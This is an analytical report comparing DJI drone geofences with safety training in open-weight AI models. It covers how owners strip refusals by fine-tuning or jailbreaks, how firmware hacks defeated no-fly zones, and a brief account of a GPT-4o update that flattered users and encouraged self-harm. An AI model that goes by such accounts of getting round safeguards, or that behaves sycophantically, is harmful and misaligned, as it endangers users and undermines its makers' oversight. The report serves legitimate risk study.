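# When owners remove built-in safety limits from drones and open-weight AI models

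## What is an onboard limit, and what changes when the owner wants it gone?

An onboard limit is a restriction that a device or an AI model enforces on itself. The company behind the product installs it before sale or release. After that, the limit has to work no matter who has the product, including people who don't want it.

Until January 2025, a drone made by the Chinese firm DJI would not normally take off beside a major American airport unless the company unlocked it. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) described how the drone used a built-in GPS receiver to check its position against a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot through an app and would not enter the restricted airspace. DJI has since turned its American no-fly zones into Enhanced Warning Zones, where the pilot can dismiss the warning and fly on (DJI, 2025).

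In August 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released two language models called gpt-oss for anyone to download. Someone who runs one at home and asks for help with a weapon should get a refusal, even with the internet connection switched off. OpenAI's paper on the release, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), says the model learned in training to refuse certain unsafe requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the models follow the company's safety policies "by default". The phrase implies that the limits hold until somebody changes them. DJI had used it ten years earlier, in a statement Leswing quoted, about drones that would not take off in sensitive places.

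In this report, the maker is the company that builds the device or trains the model and installs the limit. The owner is whoever physically controls the hardware or holds a copy of the model, whether or not they are the legal owner. Firmware is the software stored in a device to run its hardware. A geofence is a boundary on a stored map that a drone compares with its position from satellite navigation.

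An AI model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of data, and makers themselves use it to teach these refusals.

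### The three parts of a limit

Any onboard limit has three parts: the information it uses, the decision based on that information, and the action it blocks. For the drone near the airport, the information is a satellite position and a stored map. Software compares the two to decide whether the drone is inside a boundary. The blocked action is take-off, or flight across that boundary.

For the downloaded model, the information is the text of the request, the conversation before it and any standing instructions. A very long calculation with the weights produces the decision. The limit blocks the answer the model would otherwise have written.

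The owner has all three parts. The drone's receiver, map, firmware and motors are all on the drone itself. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer writes the input, stores the weights that turn it into a decision, and controls the machine that produces the reply.

An onboard limit is a protection inside the product, so an owner who wants to remove it already has the machine it runs on. Most drone owners don't know how to alter the firmware, but software engineers still treat this as a distinct and unfavourable position for the defender, which they call the "man-at-the-end" model. The attacker in this model has full control of the machine running the protected software and can study it there with any tool. *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* (2020) gives two places where the defender can put a protection: inside the software itself, or on remote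 servers that the defender controls.

### A limit on somebody else's machine

Most people who use a leading AI model never have a copy of its weights. They type into a website or an app, or their software sends requests through an API (a connection between programs), and the model runs in a data centre under its maker's control.

Such a user still supplies the information and can word a request misleadingly. Hosted limits fail this way quite often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) mentions one crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models. But the maker still controls the decision and the blocked action, and can watch the attempts and respond. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do: monitor use, cap the rate of requests, revoke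 access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model. The maker can do none of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded.

Two OpenAI releases show the difference between hosted and downloadable models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two downloadable models, which had over 3 million monthly downloads from the sharing site Hugging Face when the paper was written. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

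| | Drone with a no-fly zone | Downloaded model | Model on its maker's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Position and map, held in the drone | Text from the owner | Text from the user |
| Decision | Firmware in the drone | Weights on the owner's machine | Weights and filters on the maker's machines |
| Blocked action | Take-off or entry | A harmful answer, produced on the owner's machine | A harmful answer, produced on the maker's machines |
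| What the maker can do later | Offer updates through the app | Nothing to existing copies | Monitor, repair, cut off, withdraw |

In an intermediate arrangement, some makers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. A customer can use fine-tuning to weaken the model's refusals, but Toh and Jain point out that the maker can detect the attempt and revoke the result. So who runs the machine seems to matter more than whether an outsider can influence the weights.

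DJI's system for unlocking no-fly zones also combined company and onboard control. DJI controlled the official way to lift the limit, with staff who reviewed applications and issued licences. But the check ran on the aircraft, which was in the owner's possession.

### Four kinds of owner

How much the owner's access matters depends on what the owner wants. For judging a limit, it helps to divide owners into careless, authorised, impatient and determined. This works better than the drone industry's existing division of troublesome pilots into "clueless, careless and criminal", which leaves out pilots who have every right to be there. Andy Sage, who ran drone traffic management at the British air traffic company NATS, was criticised for using that phrase in 2019, and McNabb (2019), in *"Clueless, Careless and Criminal" Description of Drone Pilots Isn't Original*, called it neither original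 nor useful.

Careless owners do not know the rule, or forget it. DJI says it built its geofencing to stop pilots from "unintentionally" entering restricted airspace, and Schroth (2016), in *DJI releases public beta of GEO*, wrote that the company was trying to keep people from "doing stupid things". These owners are not trying to get around the limit, so even a weak one can stop them.

With models, a careless developer can weaken a safety limit without meaning to. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes this as accidental tampering, in which fine-tuning a model for some harmless purpose also weakens its refusals. Drones have no obvious equivalent.

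Authorised owners have permission, or a good reason, and the limit blocks them by mistake. Leswing's example is an airline that wants to inspect its own fleet by drone. He added that such exceptions might be fairly common, since 71% of the US government's approvals for commercial drone use at the time involved DJI hardware. Correcting these mistakes could be slow. DJI conceded in January 2025 that a pilot might get instant clearance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and still have to wait for the company's manual review. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, a guidance page for emergency services, supplied a template letter for agencies to put on their letterhead.

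The fault here lies in relying on a position and a map, which do not record who has permission. A model's refusal has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about the gaps in national defences against biological attack, which a student, a health official or an attacker could ask in exactly the same words.

Impatient owners want the limit gone but give up if there is no easy workaround, so even small obstacles can stop them. Bengio and colleagues think many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to strip safeguards from an open-weight model, and they describe removing a model from the main download sites as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. But impatient owners can also use a copy that someone else has altered. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that one altered copy can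 reach a large number of users if it is passed on.

Determined owners will pay for a bypass or do the work themselves, though either can be expensive or difficult. Tse and colleagues expect the danger from the largest open-weight models to lie mainly with well-resourced groups, because fine-tuning and running those models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Determined owners are not necessarily malicious. Some are researchers, and others simply resent the restriction.

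People also move between the groups. A fire crew may go from being an authorised owner to an impatient one if its unlock request is waiting for review during an emergency.

### Accident prevention and security

Engineers have long distinguished protection against unintended harm from protection against intentional harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) calls the first "safety" and the second "security". Usage in AI is less consistent. The glossary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts malicious misuse under safety, and "safety training" covers both kinds of protection. "Accident prevention" is a clearer name for protection against unintended harm.

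Measures against accidents and security measures need different tests. A measure against accidents works if it catches most ordinary mistakes, and a known way around it does little damage because people who are making a mistake aren't looking for one. A security measure has to stop people who are looking for a way around it and can share what they find. One easy, reliable bypass may be enough to defeat it, even if it works against everyone else.

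The same limit can therefore be good at preventing accidents but poor as security, and makers have not always been clear about which they were offering. In January 2025 DJI wrote that its system had "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool", which describes accident prevention. Its 2015 statement was broader, referring to places that raise "safety or security concerns". The map included prisons, where the worry is presumably smugglers at least as much as lost hobbyists. The 2025 description better fits what a check inside the owner's own aircraft can do.

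OpenAI's safety training for gpt-oss had security aims, since it covered jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. But the company did not count on the refusals holding against an owner who changes the weights. It fine-tuned its own model as an attacker might and measured what the altered versions could do in biology, chemistry and hacking. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI found these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. This kind of test measures how dangerous a model could be without its limit, which is the right thing to measure when an owner is determined to remove it.

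### Where drones and models differ

A geofence is an explicit check that programmers wrote at a definite place in the code, and the same position on the same map should give the same result every time. Safety training instead shifts a great many of a model's weights slightly, which produces a tendency to refuse that has no single location and is stronger for some phrasings than others. Rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps is sometimes enough to get an answer. Fine-tuning can shift the tendency back because it changes the same weights that safety training adjusted.

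Makers can also add separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. These are valuable on a hosted service, but when they are released alongside open weights, the owner can trivially disable them, as Casper and colleagues note.

Drones and models also differ in how easily a modified version spreads. People can share modified drone firmware as a file, but each recipient needs an aircraft to put it on. With a model, the file is the product, and copying it costs almost nothing, though running a very large one can be expensive. Release also goes in one direction only, as Tse and colleagues put it, since a maker can open a closed model at any time but can never close it again.

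A drone can still be seen in the sky after its geofence is removed. Most drones in American airspace must also carry Remote ID, which broadcasts by radio the drone's identity, its position and the location of its operator or take-off point. The FAA's *Remote Identification for Drone Pilots* explains that authorised public safety officials can ask the agency who owns a drone. An altered model on a private computer sends no comparable signal. Its owner can change it, build it into other software and pass it on without the maker knowing.

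## How did DJI's no-fly zones work, and whom did they stop?

DJI introduced its first no-fly zones in 2013. From late 2015 it replaced them with Geospatial Environment Online (GEO), which blocked flights in the United States until January 2025. GEO blocked flights only in the most sensitive areas. Across much larger areas, it warned pilots but let them fly.

### From a message to a full block

When a drone's satellite position put it in or near a zone on its stored map, how the drone responded depended on the type of zone. The table is based on DJI's help page *Airport GEO Zones*, which describes the airport map as the company redrew it in late 2018.

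| Zone | Where it lay around an airport | What the drone did | How a pilot could go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning Zone | Out to about 8 km | Showed a message | Just keep flying |
| Enhanced Warning Zone | A 2 km band around the Authorization Zone | Showed a warning and waited | Confirm in the app |
| Authorization Zone | An oval reaching 4 km from the runway | Would not fly | Unlock it with a verified DJI account |
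| Altitude Zone | Widening strips beyond the runway ends | Stayed below 60 m, or 150 m further out | Fly below the ceiling |
| Restricted Zone | A rectangle 1.2 km wide, running 3 km past each runway end | Would not take off or enter | Apply to DJI |

A drone that approached a Restricted Zone slowed down automatically and hovered at the edge. It did the same at the edge of an Altitude Zone if it was flying above the zone's ceiling. A drone below the ceiling could enter but could not climb past it. A drone that had strayed into a Restricted Zone without a satellite signal landed automatically when the signal returned.

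DJI used its own judgement to draw these boundaries, which did not always match the law. It made the airspace within 15 miles of central Washington a Restricted Zone, but let pilots unlock the ring from 15 to 30 miles themselves, partly because model aircraft clubs had flown there for years. It read "airport" in a 2012 statute narrowly, so pilots near heliports got a warning at most.

Until the 2018 revision, DJI's airport zones were circles. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reviewed them and found that they restricted some areas for no safety benefit and left others without enough protection. DJI then switched to a bow-tie shape that follows the paths of aircraft landing and taking off. Two of the field studies described below, from Tampa and Daytona Beach, took place in the first half of 2018, so they tested the circular zones.

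### How a pilot applied for an unlock

Pilots had two official ways to unlock a zone, which Esri's *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS* calls self unlock and custom unlock. Self unlock opened Authorization Zones. Pilots whose accounts DJI had verified, at first by phone number or credit card, could approve their own flights. Nobody checked whether they had permission to fly there.

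Self unlock let a pilot enter an Authorization Zone without being authorised, but it made the pilot traceable. DJI explained in the questions and answers of *Airport GEO Zones* that its verification partner might give investigators the phone or card details behind an account after a safety or police incident.

Custom unlock was for Restricted Zones and required approval from DJI's staff. Pilot Institute's *How to Unlock DJI Drones*, a guide from a flight school, lists seven steps: opening an account, authenticating it, giving personal details, registering the drone, registering the pilot, filing the request and downloading the approval to the drone. The check ran on the aircraft, so the drone would not take off until it had the approval, even if DJI's staff had already granted it.

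### Temporary zones and stale data

Runways rarely move, so an old map of airports stays mostly accurate. When DJI changed the shapes of its no-fly zones in 2018, it delivered the new shapes through app and firmware updates, which it urged customers to install. A drone whose owner ignored the updates presumably kept using the older circular zones, which would have been a nuisance but still gave some protection.

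Wildfires are much harder to cover with a stored map because the FAA can close the airspace over a fire at short notice and move the boundary as the fire spreads. Leswing reported that DJI began adding such closures in 2015, using data from the airspace company AirMap, and gave a forest fire as an example of what the update would cover. DJI says the app sent users the latest closures for where they planned to fly, and that the company might also set its own temporary zones in disaster areas.

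Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, from a newsroom with ties to an investment firm, quotes the trade site DroneXL as writing that the effectiveness of DJI's temporary geofences "depends heavily on real-time connectivity". A drone that has not received a new boundary cannot check its position against it, so it flies as it would in unrestricted airspace and gives the pilot no warning.

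DJI drones flew inside at least one temporary closure while the GEO blocks were still in force. In July 2024, the FAA closed airspace over Indianapolis for a VIP visit, and radio receivers there detected two DJI drones during the closure. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a university report for the FAA, suggests that local police were probably flying them, although one drone had a poor view of the protected site and its flight worried the researchers slightly more. Police could have unlocked their drones in advance, so the blocks may not have failed.

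### What the Embry-Riddle researchers measured

The best field evidence on the zones comes from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida. Researchers there mounted AeroScope on a building and logged flights by local pilots rather than staging their own. AeroScope is a DJI device that picks up the radio link between a DJI drone and its controller and records the drone's position, height and flight path.

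In May 2018 they ran it for 13 days beside Daytona Beach International Airport. AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports* reports 192 flights by 73 DJI drones. The researchers compared the flights with DJI's zones, the FAA's map of maximum drone heights near the airport, and the recorded tracks of crewed aircraft. AIN's *Study*, a news report on the findings, reports that eight drones flew within one nautical mile of the airport's centre. One drone was at 90 feet, within a quarter of a nautical mile of a runway's approach path, seconds after an aircraft had come in to land. The aircraft had very probably descended through the drone's height.

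The researchers concluded that geofencing zones were "relatively ineffective at preventing or deterring operators from flying" unless the zones restricted the flight. They found far fewer drones in the stricter zones, and warnings seemed to make little difference.

For the team's companion study, *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (2019), Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues logged 258 detections in Tampa over 19 days in February and March 2018. None were in Restricted Zones, two were in Authorization Zones, 129 (half) were in Enhanced Warning Zones, and 227 were in at least one Warning Zone.

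That is a steep drop, and the blocks probably contributed to it. Authorization Zones were almost as empty as Restricted Zones, even though a pilot could unlock one with little more than a phone number. If the lock kept pilots out, a small obstacle was enough to stop nearly all of them.

But there are other reasons few drones would turn up in the strictest zones. Those zones lie over and around runways, while the largest group of Tampa pilots, 38%, were flying near single-family houses. The counts aren't adjusted for the size of each zone or for how many people would have wanted to fly there anyway. Some pilots probably also avoid runways out of caution.

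The 129 detections in Enhanced Warning Zones are weaker evidence that warnings fail than they seem. Wallace and colleagues treat them as cases where the pilot read a warning and flew anyway, but they could not count the pilots who read the warning and decided not to fly. Without warnings, there might have been 130 flights in those zones, or 300. Flying after a warning was not necessarily wrong either, since a pilot could receive one where the flight was legal.

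Blocked flights are missing from the data for a similar reason. AeroScope needs a radio signal, and a pilot who checked the zone map at home and went somewhere else never produced one. A drone that refused to take off would at most have left a short signal from the ground. AOPA reports that two of the Daytona detections close to the airport may have been signals of this kind.

Other drones did fly near the Daytona runways, inside a circle that DJI was supposed to unlock only for pilots with proof of FAA approval. Ryan Wallace, the lead author, told AOPA that his team did not yet know how. An official unlock, an out-of-date map or modified firmware could each explain it. He also warned that the samples were small and might not represent other places. AeroScope detects only DJI's drones, so neither study can compare them with drones that had no geofence.

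Together, the two studies make it likely that blocks kept out more people than warnings did. They don't show how many flights the blocks prevented, or whether the pilots who were stopped were careless, determined or entitled to fly there.

### Flights without FAA approval

A year later the team returned to Daytona Beach, this time to find out how many drone pilots near the airport had the FAA's permission to fly. Pilots need approval to fly drones in controlled airspace, which surrounds busier airports. The FAA's *UAS Data Exchange (LAANC)* describes an automated system that checks requests for approval against airspace data and can respond almost immediately.

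Wallace, Robbins and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating LAANC Utilization & Compliance for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, collected 30 days of AeroScope data in August and September 2019, with a break for Hurricane Dorian. They then got the FAA's records of approvals for the same period and looked for ones that matched each flight's location and time. Of the 271 flights, only 19 (7%) had a matching approval, and 93 (34.3%) went above the maximum height on the FAA's map for their location.

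The 7% is best treated as a minimum, because some pilots may have held broader permissions that the team could not match to specific flights, and others may have had approval for one square of the map but launched from a neighboring one. Still, such permissions are unlikely to account for all of the other 252 flights.

Every one of those drones was a DJI product with DJI's zones on board, though this was not a test of geofencing. Either the zones did not block the flights or the pilots unlocked them. The most likely explanation is DJI's map, which generally put controlled airspace in the mildest category, the Warning Zone, and reserved blocks for areas closer to busy runways, so a pilot could break the FAA's rules without being blocked.

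Between February and August 2024, ASSURE matched 179 of 335 Daytona flights (53%) to an approval, up from 7% earlier. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers used Remote ID receivers this time, which pick up a different set of drones over a shorter range. At Terre Haute, Indiana, the same project matched only 32%.

### The Akemann case

On 9 January 2025, two days after the Palisades Fire broke out in Los Angeles, Peter Akemann drove to a parking structure in Santa Monica and launched a drone from the top floor. Akemann was a computer game developer with a doctorate in mathematics. His lawyer later said he wanted to see whether a friend's house had burned down.

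According to *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, 2025), the man flew the drone at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it. The drone then hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting plane that scoops up water and drops it on the flames. The plane was on loan from the Government of Quebec and had two crew on board. The collision left a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in its left wing. The FAA had already closed the airspace around the fires to drones.

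The crew landed safely. AIN's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced* (2025) identifies the drone as a DJI Mini 3 Pro and reports damage to the wing's internal structure as well. The aircraft missed at least three days of firefighting. According to KYMA's *Man who flew drone into a firefighting aircraft during Palisades Fire sentenced*, investigators found no sign that Akemann had meant to hit the plane.

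Akemann agreed to plead guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison. His lawyers said they would raise several mitigating factors, including his "reliance on the DJI Drone's geo-fencing safeguard feature", which they said had failed (NewsX, *DOJ Charges Drone Operator for Hitting Super Scooper During Palisades Fire*).

This is at least possible, because DJI did not switch its American zones to warnings until 13 January, four days after the crash. *Commercial Drones*, an article in the helicopter trade magazine HeliOps, says that drone software received the boundaries of the Palisades closure and prevented flights inside them. If that is right, Akemann's drone should have stopped, and it is unclear why it did not. In DJI's general account of temporary zones, closures reach the pilot through the app, so the new boundary may never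 have reached his device. Or perhaps DJI's version of the zone had a different outline from the FAA's.

In September 2025 Judge Michael Fitzgerald sentenced Akemann to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention. He also had to do 150 hours of community service. Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) reports a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, which covered the repairs and the rent Los Angeles County had paid for a grounded aircraft. The defence had asked for no prison time and the prosecution for 30 days. Fitzgerald said that the collision could have brought the aircraft down and that a prison term was necessary to deter others.

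### Can a geofence make pilots less careful?

If the defence's claim is true, this is an example of false confidence. A pilot who expects the drone to stop at closed airspace may not look up closures, and may then be worse off than a pilot with no geofence.

That expectation was understandable, because DJI had announced in 2015 that its drones would by default stay out of sensitive places, and it advertised wildfires as one use of the temporary zones. A pilot who launches without trouble and sees no message could easily conclude that the airspace is open. A block at least alerts the pilot to a problem, but without one, the pilot can't tell whether there is no restriction or the drone lacks data about it.

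Still, the evidence that Akemann reasoned this way is weak, because it comes from his lawyers, who were seeking a lighter sentence. He could see that he was flying towards a major fire, and he kept going after losing sight of the drone, a risk that no geofence would have removed. He admitted in his plea agreement that the flight was reckless. DJI's help page calls GEO "advisory only" and makes operators responsible for checking official sources, though few buyers of a small camera drone are likely to have read it.

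The Tampa counts are weak evidence on whether geofences make pilots careless. Pilots in Enhanced Warning Zones got an on-screen warning and flew on, which looks more like indifference than misplaced trust in the system. To find out, researchers would need to ask pilots what they checked before take-off and compare those with a geofence to those without. The Akemann case makes false confidence plausible for temporary closures, but one defendant's explanation cannot show how common it is.

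Having the app show when it last received the list of closures might be simpler than improving the geofencing. That would at least let a pilot tell open airspace from missing data.

### Pilots with permission and a grounded drone

The zones also stopped pilots who were legally allowed to fly. FAA approval did not lift the drone's built-in restrictions, so the pilot still had to go through DJI's separate procedure. For the strictest zones, that meant showing DJI the FAA approval.

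Aloft, which makes airspace software for drone pilots, argued that geofences might be "casting too wide of a net" over trained professionals who already followed the FAA's rules. Aloft has a commercial interest in such customers, but DJI said much the same. DJI wrote that virtually every area that seemed suitable for a permanent geofence turned out to have authorised operators who needed to get in. This was its main reason for offering unlocks, and it called a geofence with no exceptions "the wrong approach".

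Temporary closures were a particular problem for emergency services. Many of them, like the Indianapolis closure of July 2024, exempt police, firefighting and air ambulance flights on active missions, but a boundary on a stored map doesn't include that exemption. A zone that keeps the sky clear for firefighting aircraft can therefore also ground the drone a fire crew wants to use to find the edge of the fire.

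Agencies asked DJI for broad unlocks in advance. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance* provides a template letter for asking DJI to lift its geofencing across Colorado for every drone an agency owns or operates. A statewide unlock makes sense for a crew that cannot predict where the next emergency will be, but it also removes the protection against ordinary mistakes, including near airports where the agency has no reason to fly.

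The Embry-Riddle data can't show how often the zones grounded authorised pilots, because the sensor couldn't distinguish a crew that gave up and sent a helicopter from a smuggler who stayed at home. Neither flew a drone for it to detect. To help authorised pilots, Robbins and Wallace (2019), in *Assessing sUAS Operator Flight Behavior & Potential Interference with Aviation Operations*, recommended that each automated FAA approval include a code to unlock the geofence for the area it covered. The code would have given the drone some information about permission as well as position. DJI could then also have blocked more controlled airspace without shutting out pilots who had asked the FAA first.

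## How have drone owners removed the limits, and how did DJI respond?

*Russian Drone Mod Jailbreaks DJI Safety Feature* (Reagan, 2017) describes a modification for DJI drones that a Russian company was selling in the summer of 2017 for around $350, as either software or hardware. A modified drone could climb above 500 metres and enter DJI's no-fly zones, including areas that DJI's ordinary unlocking system kept closed, such as the airspace directly over a runway.

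The company presented its customers as authorised owners. A spokesperson, who asked not to be named, complained to Reagan that even with all the right documents "it takes too long to get approval from DJI". They also said that DJI was stricter than the law in many countries, and that firefighters, emergency services and police had sent the company many requests.

Some of this is believable, because DJI did draw its zones by its own judgement and later admitted that its manual reviews could delay pilots who already had clearance. But the company selling the modification had an obvious interest in describing its customers this way, and it gave no figures. The modification also included no check on who was buying it, so a fire crew and someone who wanted to film airliners from the end of a runway would have paid the same price for the same product.

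DJI had recently added locations in Iraq and Syria to its no-fly map, and supporters of the zones argued that this could stop the Islamic State group from flying explosives into crowds. But to stop an armed group, a geofence has to withstand deliberate attempts to remove it, and $350 is a small expense for people who are already building bombs.

Other owners removed the limits themselves. Press reports that summer described people changing their drones' flight parameters, the stored values that govern how a drone flies, to get around the geofence. Murison (2017) spoke to some of them for *DJI Issues Firmware Update to Prevent Hackers Evading Geo*. Many wanted to avoid the zone restrictions and the height limit. Others enjoyed taking on the industry leader, or were protesting against a restriction they thought DJI had no right to impose.

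### DJI's 2017 update

DJI announced that a recent firmware update for all its drones had fixed the reported problems. It said it would investigate further reports and release more fixes without announcing them. It warned that modified drones could fly unstably and that its warranty would not cover any resulting damage. It also pointed owners to its official unlocks and to its development kit for people who wanted to write their own software.

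Murison doubted that this would end the matter. One owner who was altering drones told him that DJI's comment was "completely worthless". The owner said the update had come out weeks before the announcement and his group had kept hacking since then. By then, ways to reinstall older firmware were widely available, and he said his group routinely switched between versions. DJI told Murison that it had published the statement mainly to have something on its website to link to.

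In the statement, Victor Wang, DJI's technology security director, also described the geofence's purpose oddly, saying it was there to inform customers about sensitive airspace. Murison objected that the system plainly did more than inform people, and he wished the company would admit it. The update supports his objection, because an information service doesn't need to be patched against customers who have decided to ignore it. In practice, DJI was treating the geofence as a security measure, at least some of the time.

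### Why an update could not settle it

DJI could write better firmware, offer it through the app and load it on every new drone it sold. But people who already owned drones with the known flaws could decline the update, or go back to an older version if they regretted installing it.

DJI could also try to make the drone reject old firmware. But that check would also be software on the owner's drone, so people could look for a way around it, as they did with the geofence.

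The other difficulty is that a workaround found on one drone will generally work on every drone of the same model that runs the same firmware. Suppose a skilled person needs 1,000 hours to find a flaw and turn it into something usable. That is far too much work for one owner, but if 10,000 owners use the result, it averages six minutes each.

The difficulty of altering firmware gives less protection once somebody publishes or sells a workaround, because owners then need only follow instructions or pay for help instead of working it out themselves. A limit that only determined owners could defeat may be within reach of less determined ones a few days later.

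DJI also has to fix every serious flaw in every version that owners can still run, because the people working against it need only one unfixed flaw.

Updates still protect drones whose owners install them for some other reason, such as a new camera feature or a fix for a flight problem. Owners who refuse an update give up those improvements. Sellers of workarounds also have to keep revising their products, since a new version may break them. Losing the warranty probably deterred some people as well, though mainly those with an expensive drone and only a mild grievance.

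By 2020 DJI was also running a "bug bounty" programme, paying outside researchers up to $30,000 to report security flaws before other people could use them. The Russian company could take in as much from 86 sales at $350 each, so exploiting a flaw could pay more than reporting it. DJI also still has to fix reported flaws through updates, which some owners don't install.

### Disabling altered apps

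Some people had altered the app that pilots use to fly DJI's consumer drones, rather than the drone itself, so DJI's next defence ran on the owner's phone.

DJI said in 2020 that when its systems detected an unofficial version of its app, such as one with the geofencing or height restrictions removed, they notified the user and required them to download the official version from DJI's website. If the user refused, DJI disabled the altered app.

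This was much stronger than the 2017 approach, which let owners decline a firmware update and keep a working drone with its old flaws. Now, owners who refused to replace an altered app would lose the app, and with it the normal way to fly the drone.

DJI gave this explanation in response to criticism of the app's update mechanism. The French security firm Synacktiv had reverse-engineered DJI GO 4, the company's main app for recreational drones, and a second firm, GRIMM, had validated its work in a report. They found that the app could download and install its own updates from DJI, outside Google Play, the usual app store for Android users. River Loop Security's *Security Questions Regarding the Recent DJI Go 4 App* (2021) reports that GRIMM considered this a violation of Google's developer policies.

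The objection was to the power this gave DJI over people's phones. If DJI can replace a hacked app with an official one, it can send the phone any other code the same way, without Google reviewing it first. Most people keep far more sensitive information on their phones than flight records. Owners with unaltered apps had this mechanism on their phones too.

DJI replied that the update function served "the very important safety goal" of countering hacked apps. It called the vulnerabilities hypothetical and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited them. It also disputed some of the findings. The researchers had reported that DJI GO 4 could restart itself without user input, but DJI said it had been unable to reproduce this.

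Synacktiv followed up about a week later with a report on DJI Pilot, another of the company's apps. In a reply that DroneXL published in full, DJI accused Synacktiv of leaving out that copies of DJI Pilot from Google Play updated only through Google Play. DJI said the app updated only with the user's permission, and that only the version on DJI's website updated from that site, for customers in countries without Google Play. DJI had released a new version of DJI GO 4 on 31 July 2020 that sent automatic safety updates through Google Play.

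That was a real concession, since it meant DJI had to go through Google to reach the phone. But the point about consent is weaker than it sounds, because anyone with an altered app had to agree to the update to keep using the app.

A year later, River Loop Security reported that a newer version of DJI GO 4 still used its own updater to install versions from outside Google Play. River Loop also found four different builds with the same version number and DJI's official signature, so users could not easily tell which one they had. The version DJI distributed directly asked for more permissions than the Google Play version, including permission to install other software.

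DJI and River Loop Security may have been partly talking about different copies of the app. The extra permission appeared in the copy from DJI's servers, and DJI had said in its reply about DJI Pilot that the website version of that app updated itself differently from the Google Play version. However, River Loop Security found a Google Play reviewer complaining about the automatic updates. It also noted that DJI Fly, the newer app for consumer drones, was no longer in Google's store and that users had to download it directly. Google could therefore no longer check what DJI sent to Android users of that app.

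### The price of holding a limit against the owner

To enforce a limit against an unwilling owner, DJI had to keep some control over a drone it had already sold and, in this case, over the owner's phone. It had to be able to inspect the software the owner was running and replace or disable it, even if the owner objected.

Owners who have no interest in flying near runways may still want to be able to cut their drone's connection to DJI, because they worry that the drone might send data to China. Much of the argument in 2020 was about that possibility. But a company trying to keep its limits in place wants the connection to stay open.

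The DJI Pilot app had a privacy setting called Local Data Mode, which cut it off from the internet. DJI acknowledged that turning it on also stopped the drone from receiving new flight restrictions and stopped the user from unlocking some zones. A pilot using the mode might therefore miss a new closure around a wildfire, or have permission to fly in a zone but be unable to unlock it without going online.

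DJI gave up the limit for customers who cared most about independence. Its Government Edition drones had no geofencing, and DJI said they sent it no data and took software updates only offline. Other government agencies could join a programme that unlocked a whole region at their request and needed no internet connection after activation. These arrangements were sensible for customers DJI had reason to trust, but they also suggest that the company had no way to enforce its zones that such customers would accept.

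Secrecy has a similar drawback, because code that is hard to analyse slows down both people who want to strip out the geofence and people checking, on behalf of the phone's owner, what the app does. River Loop Security could not confirm whether DJI had dealt with the earlier criticisms, partly because DJI had written its app in a way that made it very hard to analyse.

DJI's approach can still be defended. A drone can injure people who never agreed to its owner's choices, which is a better reason to interfere with a customer's property than protecting sales of spare parts. DJI pointed out that American aviation bodies, including the FAA's advisory committee on drones, had recognised the safety value of geofencing. But accepting this argument means accepting a permanent link between the company and every customer, including the large majority who would never have altered their drones, and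 trusting whoever controls that link in the future.

The check still ran on equipment that the owner held, so someone who could alter the app's geofencing could also look for the part that detected alterations. In a 2023 paper for the NDSS security conference, Schiller and colleagues described flaws that could also let someone disable countermeasures built into DJI's drones themselves.

### The Russian "1001" firmware

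The largest claimed numbers come from the war in Ukraine, where the Russian and Ukrainian armies have both used DJI drones. DJI opposes military use of its products and halted sales to both countries, so the drones generally arrive through third parties.

A volunteer group that calls itself Russian Hackers for the Front set up a Telegram channel in July 2023. Within weeks it had released firmware called "1001" for the DJI Mavic 3, a small commercial drone that both sides were flying. According to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*, drones with "1001" ignored no-fly zones and DJI's limits on height and distance. They could also fly without satellite positioning, which helps when the enemy is transmitting false signals. They stopped broadcasting the identification signal that DJI's AeroScope receivers rely on, so those receivers could not detect them.

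The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* adds that the firmware allowed the use of high-capacity batteries. The group extended the firmware to other DJI models, kept adding support for DJI's latest official versions, and had reached version 53 by the summer of 2025. Shakirov also writes that once "1001" was on a drone, nobody could reverse the change.

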